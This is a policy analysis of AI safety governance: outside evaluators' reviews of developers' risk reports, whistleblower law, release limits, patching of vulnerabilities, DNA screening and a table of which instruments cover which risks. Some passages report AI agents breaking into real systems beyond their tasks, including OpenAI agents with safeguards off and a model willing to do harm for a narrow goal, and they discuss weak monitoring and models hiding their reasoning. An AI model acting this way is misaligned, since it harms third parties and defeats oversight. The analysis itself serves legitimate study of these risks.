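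Anthropic has also experimented with publishing its reviewers' opinions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act against the company's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. The company released the report with one review by two other employees and another by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Publishing the reviews lets readers see disagreements but doesn't give the reviewers a veto.

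### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can find problems that staff have missed. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Preparing for an outside review can also help. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August after they began assembling material to share with METR. It was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then widened its search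 to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic did the searching itself, but it might have taken longer to find the January incident without an outside review to prepare for.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is harder to interpret. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims it did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from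 the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

If limited capabilities are the main reason a model is safe, the risk will rise as models improve, even if staff remain just as careful. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their text.

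In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on the risk that a model would automate research and development. It agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, but relied on evidence that had appeared since Anthropic wrote its report. METR thought the company's staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That error looks more like carelessness than deceit, but an independent reader can catch it.

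By November, METR had much more access but could still publish only part of what it knew. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

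*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what Anthropic left out of its public account of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that a factor above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing the details could intensify a race, but withholding them means that readers have to trust METR.

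### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, whereas a bank supervisor can enter a bank without the bank's permission.

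The terms vary from one job to the next. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

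METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it merely endorses what Anthropic tells it. But they don't address Gyges's point about authority, because a company can carry on as before even after an evaluator finds a serious problem and describes it accurately.

### Whom whistleblower law protects

An employee who can't persuade a manager may want to go to the authorities. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees for doing so or using contracts to silence them, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

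These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

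Critics complain that late amendments narrowed these protections. Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. In its final form, SB 53 does not protect a contractor who finds something alarming in an agent's logs, or an engineer outside the safety team who finds the same thing. Another California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, but a dangerous practice may be legal.

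The act's high threshold for danger is another problem. Early warning signs are useful because they appear before a catastrophe looks likely, but an employee who sees an agent bypass one internal restriction may have no reasonable basis for predicting harm on the scale the act requires, such as more than 50 deaths. That employee may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as current and former employees who report security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill appears not to have become law, and it will lapse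 if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives both sides.

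Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

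The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They worried that the way the company talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three shared or which rule they broke. A developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, including information it gives evaluators. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

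But the dismissals could discourage staff from talking to METR even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and may have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining the rule without revealing the information. So far, the evidence of a chilling effect consists of statements from three people who know the company well and are in a dispute with it.

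SB 53 might not have protected them even if their communications had concerned a catastrophic risk, because its list of protected recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. This leaves a gap in protection for the people who work most closely with outside investigators.

### Judging a culture from outside

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor guide to its safety culture. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital nursing units and found higher recorded rates of medication errors in units with better leadership and more openness, most likely because nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. Similarly, an AI developer that discloses no escaped agents may have excellent controls or may not be checking for escapes.

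A more informative test is what a company discloses that nobody else would have found. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several failures that Anthropic reported about itself in August 2026. The company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources, and let grading influence a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. The disclosures suggest that staff could report embarrassing mistakes, but they also show that those mistakes got past whatever checks the company had.

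How a company explains a failure is another clue, because it is likely to fix only the causes it identifies. One item on Calvin's list is a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to poor operational security and to the models' own behaviour, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

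A developer's sacrifices are harder to fake than its statements. Amodei answered Calvin with his own list, which included strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delayed model and support for SB 53. He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. A critic could do the same for most signs of a good culture.

| Sign | How a company could fake it | What would be more convincing |
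|---|---|---|
| It reports its own failures | By reporting minor ones and omitting serious ones | Outsiders choose which records to search |
| It delays a launch for safety | By relabelling a delay it needed anyway | A dated internal objection that led to the delay |
| It invites evaluators | By restricting their access or editing their findings | A public contract that the company cannot end at will |
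| Few employees complain | By frightening them or binding them to secrecy | An anonymous staff survey that an outsider runs and publishes |
| It has a strict written policy | By rewriting the policy before it becomes costly | A promise that the company kept at real expense |

### The five test risks

Safety culture is most useful against loss of control inside a developer. The company's own staff see the warning signs first, often months before a release, and can narrow an agent's permissions or stop a test the same day. No other instrument acts so early. Safety culture fails if monitoring misses the warning signs, if staff don't recognise them, or if executives overrule the staff.

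A developer's safety culture can also protect chatbot users, because employees may see dangerous conversations long before a court does. A company that listens to them can remove a harmful feature within days. But SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only when the risk is catastrophic. Employees may also find it harder to persuade the company to remove a harmful feature if it keeps people on the app.

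A developer's safety culture helps prevent misuse mainly before release, when staff can insist on better tests, stronger security for the weights or a narrower launch. After release, staff can still close suspicious accounts, unless the company has published the weights.

A careful culture may help a company resist the temptation to race, but it has no direct effect on what a rival does. Competition can also weaken that culture. If executives believe that a competitor will launch next week, they are less likely to listen to an engineer who asks for another month of tests, and after a few refusals the engineer may stop asking.

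Safety staff have almost nothing to report about diffuse social harms. When an employer uses a model to replace workers, for example, the model is working as its developer intended, and the employer made the decision to replace them.

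## Testing what release limits and outside defences can prevent

A developer with a strong safety culture can still supply a model to someone who uses it to attack a hospital. Release limits can keep attackers from getting a capable model, and outside defences can make an attack harder to carry out or less damaging, whichever model the attacker uses.

### Limits at the model

In a staged release, a developer lets defenders use a model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish by itself. It gave selected firms and open-source projects access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000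 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in critical software. Their head start lasted about five months, until the Chinese developer Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities.

The value of those months of delay depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they fix 20 percent of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, about a third are left after five months. At 5 percent a month, about 77 percent are left, so attackers who get the model late still have most of them to exploit.

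Developers also use filters, programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks many legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Filters also struggle with security work, because a hospital's own staff and a criminal may both ask a model to look for flaws in the same software.

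Checks on customers can reduce this problem by letting known defenders make requests that the filter would otherwise block. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 Anthropic merged its access programmes for security work into three tiers. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve, so the filters still fall short by its own standards.

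### What survives when the weights are public

Filters and customer checks run on the developer's computers, alongside the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere can leave these protections out.

| Limit | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Staged release | It ends, although defenders keep whatever they have already fixed |
| Checks on customers | They no longer apply, because anyone can download the model |
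| Filters on requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
| Training the model to refuse | Users can train the refusals away |
| Removing dangerous material from training | The model still lacks what it never learned, unless someone teaches it |

Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 before publishing the weights in November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises at a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

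Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
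| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which could matter for a long attack. If an attack needed five such tasks in a row, and the model had the same independent chance of success at each, its chance of completing all five would fall from 61 to 35 percent. But an attacker can usually try again. The cuts also removed only about a sixth of the new model's advantage over Kimi K3, and an attacker who wanted the higher score could download DeepSeek's model instead.

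Maier explains that Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability with an open model, and the company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. An outside test fits this claim. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated computer networks as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Staying behind the frontier gives weak protection when the frontier moves this fast, because anyone can now download a model that can do roughly what the best restricted models could do a few months ago.

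Removing material from training data may work better for biology than for hacking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of small language models. The models then resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt. Hacking is probably harder to separate out, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also needed to repair code.

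### Whether defenders fix flaws fast enough

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to searches with AI.

Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of published flaws. That share has held steady, so when the number of published flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws published in 2025. VulnCheck has already recorded 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026.

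Other counts differ on the size of the increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites a Cisco research team that used a US government list of flaws known to have been exploited. Additions to that list rose 37 percent, while published flaws rose 105 percent. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's finding that exploitation grew by almost 100 percent. Attackers have also become quicker. According to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

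Defenders can cope with the numbers if they can tell which flaws matter. In October Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories, and attackers had already exploited only one of the flaws, Hinton reports. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told federal agencies to set repair deadlines by asking four questions:

- Can someone reach the system from the internet?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
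- Can they automate the attack completely?
- How much control would they gain?

In the worst case an agency has three days. The directive doesn't bind hospitals, water companies or anyone else outside the federal government, though they may run the same software.

Project Glasswing shows how far repairs can fall behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as of 2 November and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the software (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them. Since early September, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries, but the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 (VulnCheck,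 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*).

The real repair rate is higher, but thousands of known flaws remain open. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. The total is 629, or about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws listed as reported. Neither the review nor the dashboard counts repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

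People have to check each reported flaw before anyone repairs it. By October, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and staff had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which left the checking to those maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Poireault.

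AI could also write the repairs, but early results are poor. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes to an attack or changed how the software behaved. The test used models from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

Defenders may soon have less time as well. From 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes details of serious flaws, and 45 days for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A short deadline is sensible if attackers will find the flaw anyway, but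 otherwise it exposes users whose maintainer needed the other 60 days to fix it.

### Who must screen orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but the rules leave wide gaps.

| Place | Rule | Whom it binds | Whom it leaves out |
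|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 White House framework, which President Trump in May 2025 ordered officials to revise or replace | Researchers spending federal money, who must buy from suppliers that screen | Privately funded buyers, and suppliers that serve only them |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Any supplier or buyer that ignores it |
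| European Union | The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 and which would make screening compulsory | Nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it | Even then, suppliers that sell only outside the EU |

Trump's order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement, which left the framework's status unclear. A revised version would still not cover private buyers if it remained tied to federal funding.

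The share of orders that suppliers screen is a poor measure of protection. Even if suppliers screen 90 percent of all orders, an attacker can look for a supplier in the other 10 percent. Voluntary screening also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, since they pay for the checks and lose customers who dislike delay. A legal duty on every supplier would remove that disadvantage within one country, but covering orders from abroad would still require an agreement between governments.

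Screening can miss a dangerous order, so governments also need to be ready to respond. Laboratories can watch for unusual infections, and health services can stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Hospitals can keep offline copies of their records, so that a cyberattack interrupts their work for hours instead of weeks. These preparations also help against natural outbreaks and ordinary computer failures, so the money is not wasted if no AI-assisted attack comes.

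### Restricting access or building resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider can detect the fraud from other signs, such as where the message came from. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if governments let only a few organisations control powerful models, power becomes concentrated and everyone depends on the same few systems. They would put the effort into resilience instead, meaning the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm.

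Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to weaken as capable models multiply, though they don't oppose them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, they sort outside measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Governments could avoid some cyberattacks on a hospital by prosecuting criminals, while the hospital could defend itself by updating its software and use offline records to help remedy the damage.

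Supporters of restriction can reply that resilience takes time that defenders don't have. Maintainers have fixed only a small part of the flaws Glasswing reported, and a small hospital may not install a fix until months after it is available. Defenders have to close every important flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Fasano and colleagues argue that Zhipu significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users by releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards.

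Advocates of resilience can answer that restriction gained only five months. It also keeps useful tools from defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help teams examine old code that rarely gets a security review, and a hospital may prefer a model it can run without sending its data to another company. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is limited because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer, and a month is short compared with the 80 days that attackers typically take to exploit a published flaw.

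Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, and Moonshot attracts users by giving its weights away.

The disagreement narrows when it concerns a particular danger. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, and victims can eventually undo the damage from most cyberattacks. For software, a short restriction followed by wide access makes sense if someone pays for checking and repairs in the meantime. Nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly, and deaths are permanent. Few ordinary users need a model's help with dangerous pathogens, so restricting that knowledge also deprives fewer people of useful help. The case for lasting restriction is therefore much stronger in biology than in software. But the restriction would also have to cover developers of open-weight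 models, since one unfiltered release would undo it.

### The five test risks

| Test risk | Limits at the model | Outside defences |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a chatbot user | Filters and age checks can help while a company runs the service | Parents, schools and crisis services can help, if they know about the problem |
| Misuse by an attacker | They can delay it, but most stop working once someone publishes similar weights | They work against any model, but only where defenders have put them in place |
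| Loss of control inside a developer | Most begin too late, at release | Well-defended systems resist escaped agents as well as criminals |
| Racing | They can worsen the pressure on a careful developer | They don't affect it |
| Diffuse social harm | Very little effect | Repairs and screening do nothing, but public support can soften the losses |

Release limits and outside defences help most against misuse, and they work best together. A staged release only postpones attacks unless defenders make repairs in the meantime, and defenders who get no warning may have to make repairs during an attack. Even the combination protects small organisations less well, because they receive the warnings but lack the staff to act on them.

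A filter can stop a companion chatbot from discussing suicide methods with a teenager, though it can also cut off a conversation that was helping. If the chatbot runs on an open-weight model, the company offering it has to add the filter itself. A court or regulator can make the company do this, but the model's developer can't.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on OpenAI's own computers, where customer checks don't apply and staff had switched off some safeguards. Removing dangerous material from training would apply even there, since it changes what a model can do before anyone uses it. Outside defences also let a company secure its systems without knowing whether an intruder is a person or a runaway agent.

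A developer that holds back a model gives up revenue, and a rival that releases a similar one can take its customers. Staged release therefore depends on the same mutual restraint as a slower training schedule. That restraint is easier to sustain for a few months than for years, particularly if developers earn some income by giving defenders early access.

Filters and customer checks are not designed to stop an employer from replacing staff with AI. Outside measures can help only as adaptation in the broad sense used by Bernardi and colleagues, which includes remedies after the harm. Unemployment insurance and retraining can reduce workers' losses, but they don't change the employer's decision.

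## Drawing up a coverage table and finding the gaps

A coverage table lists instruments in rows and risks in columns. Each column shows which instruments protect people from one risk, and each row shows how much to expect from one instrument.

To fill a cell, an analyst lists the decisions that cause the risk and asks whether the instrument would change any of them or limit the damage. If it would under current conditions, the analyst writes "acts". If it would only once some other condition is met, the analyst writes "acts only if" and states the condition. If the harm would continue at about the same rate even with full compliance, the analyst writes "does not act".

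A useful condition is one that someone could check and find false. "Acts only if officials enforce it well" applies to every law, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. "Acts only if the developer notices the problem" is better because investigators can check it. For about ten days in July 2026, for example, OpenAI did not notice a problem.

| Instrument | Harm to a chatbot user | Misuse by an attacker | Loss of control inside a developer | Racing | Diffuse social harm |
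|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Acts | Acts only if the company should have foreseen the attack and could pay for the harm | Acts only if outsiders learn what happened and the company could pay for the harm | Acts only if damages would outweigh the gain from hurrying | Does not act |
| Controls on compute | Does not act | Acts only if the attacker cannot get a suitable model that already exists | Acts only if officials check the safeguards, or stop the run, before training ends | Acts only if the limits bind all the main competitors | Does not act |
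| Disclosure and incident reporting | Acts only if the rules cover everyday harm to users | Acts only if defenders get the warning before attackers get the model | Acts only if the developer notices the problem and has to report it before anyone is hurt | Acts only if all competitors have to prove their precautions | Does not act |
| Measures that slow a race | Acts only if companies use the time to test long conversations | Acts only if every developer with a similar model slows down | Acts only if the delay covers internal use | Acts only if they bind the main competitors, who can check one another | Acts only if governments use the time to prepare |
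| Safety culture | Acts only if executives will give up a feature that keeps people on the app | Acts only if staff intervene while the weights are still private | Acts only if staff notice the warning signs and executives do not overrule them | Does not act | Does not act |
| Release limits | Acts only if whoever runs the chatbot applies them | Acts only if no similar model is freely available | Acts only if the developer removes dangerous material before training | Does not act | Does not act |
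| Outside defences | Acts only if parents, schools or crisis services know about the problem | Acts | Acts only if the AI system attacks someone outside the company | Does not act | Acts only if they include support for people who lose work |

Some of these cells may be surprising:

- Nobody can sue a company for haste, but large enough damages could still make haste a bad bet.
- Controls on compute do not protect chatbot users, even when the chatbot runs on a very large model.
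- Most release limits begin too late to prevent loss of control, but a model that never learned dangerous material lacks that knowledge inside the company too.
- A hospital that has patched its software can resist a runaway AI agent as well as a criminal.
- Reports on job losses change no employer's decision unless legislators respond by creating another instrument.

Only two of the table's 35 cells are unconditional, and even those don't guarantee full protection, because the main lawsuits over ChatGPT are undecided and most of the software flaws that AI has found remain unfixed.

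The number of cells in which an instrument could act is also a poor measure of its strength. Measures that slow a race have no cell marked "does not act", but the United States has no law that imposes a waiting period, and the best-known delay so far is a six-week one that a single company adopted voluntarily.

Cells also go out of date. For example, limits on a model's release no longer prevent misuse once a developer publishes the weights of another model that can do the same things.

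### Mentioning a risk, imposing a duty and reducing harm

Several published studies also compare AI rules with AI risks. Readers can easily mistake their results for evidence that the rules reduce those risks, because three different claims sound alike: that a document mentions a risk, that it imposes a duty related to it, and that the duty reduces the risk.

California's SB 53 requires reports of loss of control in some cases, but it neither prevented nor shortened the Hugging Face break-in.

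### What the published counts found

The largest count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the MIT risk repository, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They used a language model to classify the documents in AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. According to CSET, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then ran it on more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that an update in April 2026 raised the total to over 1,000.

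For each of the repository's 24 risks, the model recorded whether a document omitted the risk, mentioned it briefly or set out specific measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that security flaws, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency were among the most covered risks. The least covered included concentration of power, the devaluation of human work and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents interact with one another.

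*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* applies the same classifications to 684 federal documents that were last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Its categories don't match the five test risks exactly, but the closest ones give a rough comparison.

| Test risk | Closest category in the study | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
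|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a chatbot user | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Misuse by an attacker | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of control inside a developer | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Racing | Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Diffuse social harm (lost livelihoods) | Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 |
| Diffuse social harm (concentrated power) | Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |

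By comparison, 332 documents mention security flaws in AI systems, and 73 of those contain detailed measures. The figures for competitive dynamics show why it matters to separate mentions from measures. More than a third of the documents mention this risk, but only about one in six of those contains detailed measures to address it.

Franklin looked more closely at duties in a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He scored 21 prominent instruments, including laws, declarations and company policies, against 29 risks. An instrument got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for setting specific requirements or recommendations, and 3 for backing them with enforcement such as audits or penalties. The average score across all 609 pairs of instrument and risk was 0.64.

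Franklin also grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations. Only 2 percent of these (three or four) had both provisions and enforcement. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest category average, at 0.30.

This kind of average can mislead, because few instruments are meant to cover every risk. If one strong law scored 3 on a risk and the other 20 instruments scored 0, the average would be 0.14. If all 21 mentioned the risk without requiring anyone to act on it, the average would be 1.

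Franklin's comparison of individual instruments is more informative. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 on keeping AI systems under control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 on economic risks, and Google DeepMind's framework scored 0. Franklin attributes this pattern to companies writing rules about dangers they already test for and having little reason to write any about their own market power. The higher score for Anthropic's policy on control also shows a limit of scoring texts, because the score doesn't reflect that the company can rewrite its own policy but not the EU's law.

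Schwab and colleagues were the most careful to distinguish legal duties from mere mentions. They searched the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including Japan, Brazil and the European Union. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and noted each case where a completed search found nothing.

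Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas without any binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions that called for a risk assessment required anyone to share the result with a named authority.

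### What the counts cannot show

Most of the documents in AGORA are American, and most of those are federal, so the MIT and CSET results provide little evidence about the rest of the world. The federal study relies on the same language model, so its agreement with those results does not independently confirm them.

The model also makes mistakes. The MIT researchers found that it tended to count a document as covering a risk when the text merely used the language of governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model did not identify "governance failure" accurately enough for anyone to rely on that category's high ranking. The federal study's count of 267 documents that mention governance failure may contain the same error. According to the initiative, a systematic check of the model's work is still under way.

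AGORA includes bills that never became law, and the federal study counts a narrow bill the same as a major executive order. The archive also leaves out most general laws that affect AI without mentioning it. For example, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 percent of the federal documents on any group of risks mention the industry. Banks may still have considerable protection, because they already follow many rules that apply whether or not they use AI.

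This omission matters even more for diffuse social harm. Nearly all tax, employment and competition laws are general, so someone counting AI documents could find almost nothing on lost livelihoods even in a country with generous unemployment insurance.

None of the studies measures whether a rule reduces harm. Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether companies file the reports that the rules require, and Franklin describes a score of 3 as a sign of intent. The counts are therefore better for finding gaps than for confirming protection, since a duty may have no effect even when it is written into a rule. Before calling a blank cell a gap, an analyst should check whether a general law already covers it.

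### Why diffuse social harm is the largest gap

Five of the seven instruments in the coverage table do not act on diffuse social harm. The other two depend on governments preparing for it or paying for its consequences.

Suppose ten insurers each employ 1,000 people to handle claims, and an AI system can do the work of 400 of them at each company. Replacing them would eliminate 4,000 jobs. Liability would not deter the insurers because the cuts are lawful, and limits on training would not stop them because they can rent an existing model. Reporting rules would not change the decision because managers already know their own staffing figures, and neither would safety culture, because the developer's engineers have no fault to report.

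If one insurer kept all its staff, 3,600 jobs would be lost instead of 4,000. But its costs would then be higher than its rivals', so it could lose customers until it had to cut jobs too.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control, which has no single agent or defining event. Much of the work of managing this risk has to happen downstream, by governing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs.

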